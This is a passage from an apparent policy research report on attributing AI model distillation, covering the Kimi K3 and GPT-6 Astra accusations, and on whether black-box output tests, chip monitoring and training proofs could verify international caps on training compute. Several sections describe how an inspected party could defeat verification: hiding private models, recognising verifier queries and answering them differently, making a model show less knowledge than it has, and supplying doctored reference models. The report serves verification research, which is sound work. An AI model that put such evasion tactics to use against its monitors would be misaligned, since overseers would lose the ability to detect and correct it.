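Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, so anyone with the right key could test the claim properly. A neutral laboratory could run the test, compare the result with those from models not trained on the marked text, and publish the p-value without revealing the key.

### The September advisory

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls their report the government's most detailed public account so far. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies allege that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including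 Fable 5, for Kimi K2 and K3. K2 came out in 2025, before Fable existed, so the allegation about Fable can apply only to K3.

The advisory also describes the methods used, which is again evidence about traffic. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes requests that passed through cloud providers and other intermediaries, which removed identifying metadata, and systems that switched to another route when a provider blocked one. The agencies say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, a weaker claim than saying it directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

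Anthropic's September report does not support the specific claim about Fable. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted up to August and says only one distillation case involved Fable or the related, more powerful Mythos models. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, and Zhipu eventually gave up. Moonshot's forwarded requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older and weaker line of Claude models.

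The government could still be right, because the report presents selected cases and Moonshot could have reached Fable through an intermediary that Anthropic had not linked to it. But Anthropic is best placed to see such traffic, and its published evidence supports the claim that Moonshot trained on Claude much more strongly than the claim that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable.

An output test would also have trouble telling Fable from Opus, since they come from one developer and may write alike. SCOUT, the test based on grammatical patterns, usually failed when its candidates included close relatives of the true teacher. K3 could also have inherited traces of Claude from data that Moonshot collected for earlier Kimi models. A reference-based test would need an earlier model as similar to K3 as possible, but Kimi K2 has only about a third as many parameters.

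Tests of ability are even less informative about K3's origin. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, found K3 significantly weaker than the latest leading models at cyber tasks. The State Department had said in April that distilled models match the originals on some benchmarks without matching their full performance. K3's result fits that description, but it is equally consistent with K3 being an independently trained model that is weak at cyber tasks.

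### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

A further accusation came from The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs*, which reported on 28 October that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) names the models as Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash 1017. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) says the companies turned to Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards.

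The dates are plausible, but they show only that the companies had the opportunity to copy. OpenAI released Astra in early September. DeepSeek released its model about six weeks later, on 17 October, and Moonshot followed with its own. That would leave more time for fine-tuning than the 15 days in the K3 dispute. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not commented by 29 October, according to the Thai news site RYT9.

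OpenAI's watermark would probably not help to settle this case, since API customers have to switch it on themselves.

### A confirmed case

In the clearest confirmed case, Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, used the Chinese model Kimi to help build its coding model Composer 2 (Fortune, 2026). Cursor did not mention this at the launch in March 2026. A developer examining traffic from Cursor's software then noticed a model identifier containing Kimi K2.5's name, and Cursor acknowledged that it had started from that model.

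Cursor continued training Kimi's published weights, so its model was descended from Kimi rather than distilled from it. The decisive evidence was a label and an admission, so no statistical test was needed. The label alone would have been weaker evidence, because a company can give a model any name, and Cursor could have hidden the connection by changing it. Bruckner's match between Writer's Palmyra X5 and a Qwen model rests on outputs alone and is still only a statistical finding.

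### Distillation as ordinary practice

Both sides agree that distillation is common. Anthropic calls it legitimate and says leading developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to the false accounts, the breach of its terms and the secrecy. No test of a model's outputs can detect any of these, so even proof that K3 had learned from Claude would establish only part of Anthropic's complaint.

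China's government makes a broader defence. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the spokesperson says that the accusations lack evidence, that too little time passed between the American and Chinese releases for copying, and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models themselves. Fortune reports at least one such case, in which the American developer Thinking Machines used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early post-training data for its Inkling model.

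The example shows that distillation happens in both directions, but it doesn't address the accusation of using false accounts. The ministry's point that distillation is common practice doesn't support its denial either, because if nearly every developer distils other companies' models, it is more likely that Moonshot did too.

### What an attribution needs

An accuser first has to say exactly what it accuses the developer of doing. The public argument in the K3 dispute mixed several claims that need different evidence.

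| Claim | Published support | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot collected Claude's answers through false accounts | Anthropic's description of its records | An independent audit of those records |
| Moonshot trained a Kimi model on the answers | Anthropic's description of Moonshot's system for extracting reasoning | Moonshot's training records, or a watermark test |
| Moonshot used Fable's answers to train K3 | Statements by Kratsios and three US agencies | Records of requests to Fable, with dates, and Moonshot's training records |
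| K3 owes much of its ability to Claude | The agencies' general claim that distillation is at the core of the companies' strategies | Training K3 again without Claude's answers |

Claims further down the table have weaker support. A reader can consistently accept Anthropic's account of the traffic and reject the claim that much of K3's ability comes from Claude.

The accuser also has to rule out other explanations. When the evidence is account records, these include another customer of the same reseller, an employee acting alone, and someone who planted false metadata to frame a rival. Hundreds of coordinated accounts make a lone employee unlikely but do not rule out a shared reseller. When the evidence is output tests, the other explanations include purchased data, chatbot answers copied from the web, and a third model that both models learned from.

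None of the public accusations includes an error rate. Anthropic could estimate one by applying its methods to customers whose identities it has already confirmed. To claim a rate below 1 per cent, it would need to test about 300 of them without wrongly linking any to a rival developer. The sample would have to include data vendors and companies that test models, whose traffic is also heavy and repetitive, because a sample of ordinary users would understate the error rate.

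Other people also need a way to check the evidence. Anthropic has good reasons not to publish everything, since detailed indicators would help companies evade detection and the logs contain private conversations. It could still give the indicators and logs to an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement. For a model with open weights, an accuser could also publish a test that anyone can repeat.

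Accusers who agree may be relying on the same evidence. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities, so Kratsios and the three agencies may have relied partly on Anthropic's records. If those records multiply the odds of guilt by 10, three statements based only on them together multiply the odds by 10, not by 1,000. Records that OpenAI or a cloud provider had collected separately would add further evidence.

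Accusations with more serious consequences need stronger evidence. Anthropic can ban a suspicious account on fairly modest evidence, because a wrongly banned customer will notice and can complain. The September advisory suggests that providers also subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers and have no way to know. Bessent said sanctions and trade blacklisting were "on the table", which could damage a whole company and the customers who depend on its models. An accusation that could lead to such penalties needs a measured error rate and an independent check of the evidence.

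## What output tests could verify in an international agreement

An agreement between governments to limit AI development might cap training compute or model size, ban certain training data, or forbid the parties to build on one another's models. A verifier, the body that checks compliance, would have to judge whether a party had broken any of these limits. A model's outputs are good evidence of some violations but poor evidence of whether a party exceeded a cap on compute, the limit that most proposals rely on.

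### Compute thresholds in existing law

Existing laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, not to cap it. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish safety information but not a compute figure, so each one works out for itself whether the law applies.

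A 2023 US executive order also required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second as well. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days.

In all these cases, the figure comes from the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that none of the jurisdictions it reviews has an independent technical way to check that the figure is accurate or that the developer has disclosed every relevant training run. It adds that the thresholds stay fixed while the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a developer's training compute would grow from the EU's threshold to California's in about 20 months.

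### Talks and proposals

No international agreement in force is known to limit AI training, and recent talks between the United States and China have produced no announced limit. In September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November, the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes how far apart the presidents remain on wider rules. They are due to meet again in mid-December.

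Pressure for a limit comes mainly from inside the industry. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said in September that AI development needs to slow down. Their proposals depend on rivals acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

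Researchers have drafted international agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training with FLOP thresholds and track AI chips to verify compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI development. Among those that set a strict cap on training compute, the cap ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

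### Which limits leave evidence in outputs

| Limit | Evidence in outputs | False-positive rate a verifier could state | Cost of a false accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | An estimate from size or capability | Only a rough one, based on similar models | The party stops a lawful training run, or leaves the agreement |
| Model size | An estimate from factual recall | About 5% for a model at the cap, if the verifier ignores estimates less than 3.2 times the cap | The developer has to shrink or withdraw a lawful model |
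| Use of certain data | Recall of long passages or planted strings | 1 in 1,000 for one planted string | The developer has to open its training data or retrain |
| Building on another party's model | Planted replies, or unusual shared behaviour | About 1 in 8 million for planted replies, about 1% for natural behaviour | The developer loses a model it trained itself |

A ban on training on certain data is easiest to test if the data contains planted strings. Suppose an agreement forbids training on a restricted collection of biological data. The collection's keepers could add random strings to it before the ban takes effect, like the news publisher in the earlier example. If the verifier compares each of two independent strings with 999 random alternatives and both rank first, the chance of a false positive is 1 in a million. Without planted strings, the verifier would have a much weaker case,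 because a model that knows a lot of biology could have learned it from textbooks, and membership inference misses most single documents.

Planted marks also make it possible to test whether one party has built on another's weights. The figure of 1 in 8 million comes from the earlier example in which a suspect model gives at least three of ten planted replies. A ban on distillation would be harder to apply, because the agreement would have to set a limit on accidental copying.

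A model's size is harder to establish. Suppose an agreement caps models at 1 trillion total parameters, and the verifier uses Li's factual quiz, whose 90 per cent band runs from the estimate divided by 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by 3.2. To wrongly flag no more than 5 per cent of models exactly at the cap, the verifier has to ignore every estimate below 3.2 trillion. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would be almost three times the permitted size and still have less than an even chance of being flagged. A cap on size would also be a poor substitute for a cap on compute, because a developer can train a small model on much more text.

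### A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose an agreement caps each training run at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the verifier's estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten either way, the accuracy Epoch AI gives for the "Likely" entries in its database. To turn this into probabilities, assume that 90 per cent of estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

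Under a cap of 10²⁶, an estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ doesn't prove a breach, because its range runs from 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁷ and the run could have been lawful. The estimate would have to be above 10²⁷ for its whole range to be above the cap.

The run usually has to be larger still for the verifier to catch it. If a party uses exactly 10²⁷ FLOP, half of all estimates will fall below that figure, and the verifier will miss the breach. The verifier will catch the breach 95 per cent of the time if the party uses 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the cap, because even an estimate ten times too low would then reach 10²⁷.

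| Actual training compute | Multiple of the cap | Chance that the estimate is above 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 | 2% |
| 10²⁶ | 1 | 5% |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 | 13% |
| 10²⁷ | 10 | 50% |
| 3 × 10²⁷ | 30 | 78% |
| 10²⁸ | 100 | 95% |

A party that doubled the permitted compute would face only a 13 per cent risk of detection. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would be hard to hide in any case, because a million chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would take more than nine months to complete it.

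The 5 per cent in the second row is a false-positive rate, and false positives would be common under a cap because many developers would train right up to it. If 20 lawful runs used almost exactly 10²⁶ FLOP, the verifier would expect to wrongly accuse one of them. To lower the rate to 1 per cent, the verifier would have to ignore estimates below 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a party would then have to use about 260 times the cap to be caught 95 per cent of the time.

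More accurate estimates would help a great deal, because the smallest violation the verifier could reliably catch grows with the square of the error factor. The size-to-compute range calculated earlier for GPT-5.5 was about a factor of four either way. With that accuracy, the verifier could reliably catch runs at least 17 times the cap. If the estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, it could reliably catch runs at least four times the cap.

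These calculations also assume that the errors are random. A cap on compute would reward developers who get more ability from each operation, and a verifier who estimated compute from ability would overestimate how much they had used. Among developers who complied with the cap, the most innovative would therefore be the most likely to be wrongly accused. If a party's methods were three times as efficient as those used to train the verifier's calibration models, the false-positive rate for a run at the cap would rise from 5 to 19 per cent.

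A lower bound based on size avoids this problem but is far too weak. Under the earlier minimum assumptions of a 3 per cent active share and 15 trillion tokens, the verifier could prove a breach only by showing that a model has 37 trillion parameters, 13 times as many as Kimi K3.

### Unreleased, substituted and altered models

These tests require the verifier to have access to the model that broke the limit, but a party could keep that model private. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that checks of public products would miss disinformation operations, cyberattacks and unsafe research that use a private model. Even if the party releases the model, an output test can begin only once the model exists, whereas an agreement that limits training is meant to stop dangerous models from being created.

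When the verifier tests a public service, the party under inspection chooses which model answers. It could offer the public a lawful model and keep a larger one for its own use. It could also try to recognise the verifier's requests, for example by their wording or IP address, and treat them differently, though Baker and colleagues add that this may be difficult. If the party publishes a model's weights, the verifier knows which model it is testing, but not whether the party has others.

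A party can also train or configure a model to show less knowledge than it has. Ordinary product decisions can have the same effect, as the refusals of Anthropic's Sonnet 4 did on Li's quiz, with no sign that Anthropic was trying to hide anything. Making a model appear to know more than it does is harder, because it cannot recall thousands of obscure facts that it never stored. A surprisingly high result on a recall test therefore deserves more attention than a low one.

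A clean test result is almost no evidence of compliance if a party would conceal any breach. Suppose that a test wrongly flags 5 per cent of lawful models and catches 95 per cent of unconcealed breaches, but only 10 per cent of concealed ones. A clean result would divide the odds of a breach by 19 if the verifier knew that the party wasn't concealing anything, but would lower them by only about 5 per cent if any breach would be concealed.

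### Monitoring chips and data centres

The main alternative to output tests is to monitor the computation used for training. This works for unreleased models too, as long as the verifier is monitoring the chips that train them.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a system with three parts.

- Firmware on AI chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, which an inspector can retrieve later.
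- The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced the weights in the snapshot.
- Inspectors monitor the chip supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large stock of untracked chips.

The system leaves consumer devices alone and is designed to keep the developer's model, data and training settings confidential.

The second part needs a way to prove what happened during training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call such a method a "Proof-of-Training-Data". The developer uses it to convince a verifier that particular data produced particular weights, which also shows how much data and compute the training took. In one of their methods, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Another uses models' tendency to overfit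 temporarily to their training data to check whether the run included a given example. In experiments, the procedures caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including all known attacks on an earlier kind of proof.

Membership inference has to detect a similar trace in a finished model, while a verifier with snapshots and training records can check for it much closer to when the model was trained on the data.

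Baker and colleagues set out what a complete system would have to establish. Developers would first declare, in confidence, which large computing clusters they own and what they use them for. The verifier would then check four things:

- the developers really did what they declared;
- the declared activities comply with the rules;
- the declared clusters have no undeclared large-scale uses;
- there are no large hidden clusters.

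They describe six largely independent ways to do this, which they call layers. One relies on security features built into AI chips. Two use separate equipment: one uses devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and the other uses sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

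Much of the equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that parties could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that many of the ideal techniques are not yet feasible, but argue that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines one of the missing devices, a gateway that captures a cluster's network traffic so that both sides can check it later, but does not address hidden clusters.

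Measures that rely on people could start sooner. Baker and colleagues note that OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, and any of them might report a breach. A government could respond by restricting the work to a small group of closely watched staff, and AI that automates research would make this easier.

Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden clusters are the first part of the problem to become unmanageable as caps get lower. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI has located the facilities that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million of these to a company, and hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

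How much a hidden site matters depends on the agreement's cap on training compute. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, a site with 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to perform 10²⁶ operations, but it would pass a cap of 10²⁴ in about three days. If a model trained at such a site were released, its outputs might be the only public evidence of the run.

### Black-box testing in work on verification and audits

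Proposals for verifying international AI agreements make almost no use of output tests. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in the eight proposals they survey into 34 categories, from satellite surveillance to limits on chip production, and none of them consists of querying a model. This is partly because their survey covers only agreements that rely on controlling hardware. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concentrates on unauthorised development. For unauthorised deployment, where a service might be available to query, it leaves the methods to future work and suggests licences built into hardware.

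Baker and colleagues discuss tests of public products only in a footnote. Besides private models and faked answers, they object that a verifier may need to know a model's history as well as its behaviour. A model might help with a dangerous request because someone removed its safeguards by fine-tuning or because the original safeguards were weak. It could give the same answers in both cases, though only one might break the agreement. Baker and colleagues also list 15 weaker measures that could supplement the six layers. Output tests would fit best among these measures, which include less certain evaluations of models and the use of public information.

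In a similar debate about audits of AI companies, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need access to a model's weights and internal activity as well as its outputs, so that they can attack it more effectively, interpret how it works and fine-tune it. They also want auditors to see documents, code and data from the model's development. Most of the evidence on scale and origin supports them. A tester can count the parameters exactly from the weights and calculate the compute from the training records.

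*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Auditors can easily query a system repeatedly, the same methods work on any model design, and the results are concrete evidence about the system. It also says that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. That is reasonable when the company can't tell the auditor from a customer, but a state that had broken a treaty would have every reason to try to tell them apart.

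### Tests that need no consent

Once a model is public, a government can test it without asking its developer or waiting for a treaty. It doesn't have to install anything in a data centre or send inspectors abroad. If the weights are public too, other governments can repeat the test and check the result, which they can't do with secret intelligence.

An output test that is too weak to support an accusation may still give the verifier reason to ask questions. Baker and colleagues describe a series of possible responses to ambiguous evidence. The verifier could ask for clarification, then investigate the activity, then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that the party switch off its computing clusters during the investigation.

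A false alarm does more harm when the response is more severe. Answering a question may take a few days of staff time. If a chip costs $2 an hour, keeping 100,000 chips idle for 30 days wastes $144 million. Penalties for a serious breach could include sanctions and even cyber or physical attacks, so they would require far stronger evidence.

A verifier that only wants to decide which runs to investigate can use a lower threshold. In the example of the 10²⁶ cap, suppose it asks for an explanation whenever an estimate exceeds 2 × 10²⁶, instead of making an accusation above 10²⁷. It would then flag 87 per cent of runs at ten times the cap instead of 50 per cent, but it would also question 31 per cent of lawful runs exactly at the cap and 9 per cent of those that used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That many false alarms would be unacceptable for accusations but may be tolerable for questions.

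Outputs can also contradict a declaration. Suppose a party declares a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active, and 15 trillion training tokens. Its training compute would be 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the cap. If Li's quiz estimated the model at 4 trillion parameters, the declared size would be far below the estimate's 90 per cent band, which starts at about 1.3 trillion. The declaration could still be true, since the quiz overestimated DeepSeek V4 Flash about fivefold. But the verifier would have a specific reason to ask for the weights, and could then count the parameters to determine the model's size.

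Output tests can check other declarations in the same way. If a developer says it trained a model from scratch, the model should not give another company's planted replies. If it says it excluded a book, the model should not recite chapters of it. If it says its data ends in March, the model should not describe an unpredictable event from May, unless it can search the web.

Output tests are also well suited to checking a promise to share access to a particular model with other countries, which is one of the rules that Baker and colleagues consider. Those countries would want to be sure that the service wasn't running a weaker model. If an inspector could run the declared weights on a trusted machine, model equality testing could compare the outputs with those of the service. The party would gain little by hiding its best model from the test, because the test would pass only if the service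 behaved like the promised model. The party could still try to serve the promised model only to the testers, so the test requests should come from the countries' ordinary users.

### What cooperation would add

Output tests become much stronger if the agreement obliges the inspected party to help.

| What the party supplies | What the verifier could do with it |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities for the whole vocabulary | Measure the model's width, and check whether an answer came from a particular version of the model |
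| Earlier models with audited compute figures | Estimate compute from models made by the same developer |
| A model trained on the same data without the disputed texts | Test whether a collection was in the training data, using 13 or 14 pairs of documents in Banaei and colleagues' experiment |
| The order of its training data | Test whether another party's model descends from its own |

A developer's earlier models could help most with verifying a cap on compute, because comparisons between one developer's models are more reliable. If these comparisons cut the uncertainty to a factor of two, the smallest run the verifier could reliably catch would fall from 10²⁸ to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. No experiment has shown that such accuracy is possible, and a large change in the developer's methods, like the one that may have caused the 2026 fall in OpenAI's loss, would make comparisons with its earlier models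 unreliable.

The verifier would also have to trust the models and compute figures it received. A party could overstate the compute behind its earlier models, so that a later breach looked like normal progress. It could also supply a reference model that it had secretly trained on the disputed texts, which would hide their effect in the comparison. Checking these models would require the training records and proofs proposed by Shavit and by Choi and colleagues. A party that kept such records for its reference models could also keep them for its new models, and the verifier could then calculate the new models' training compute directly.
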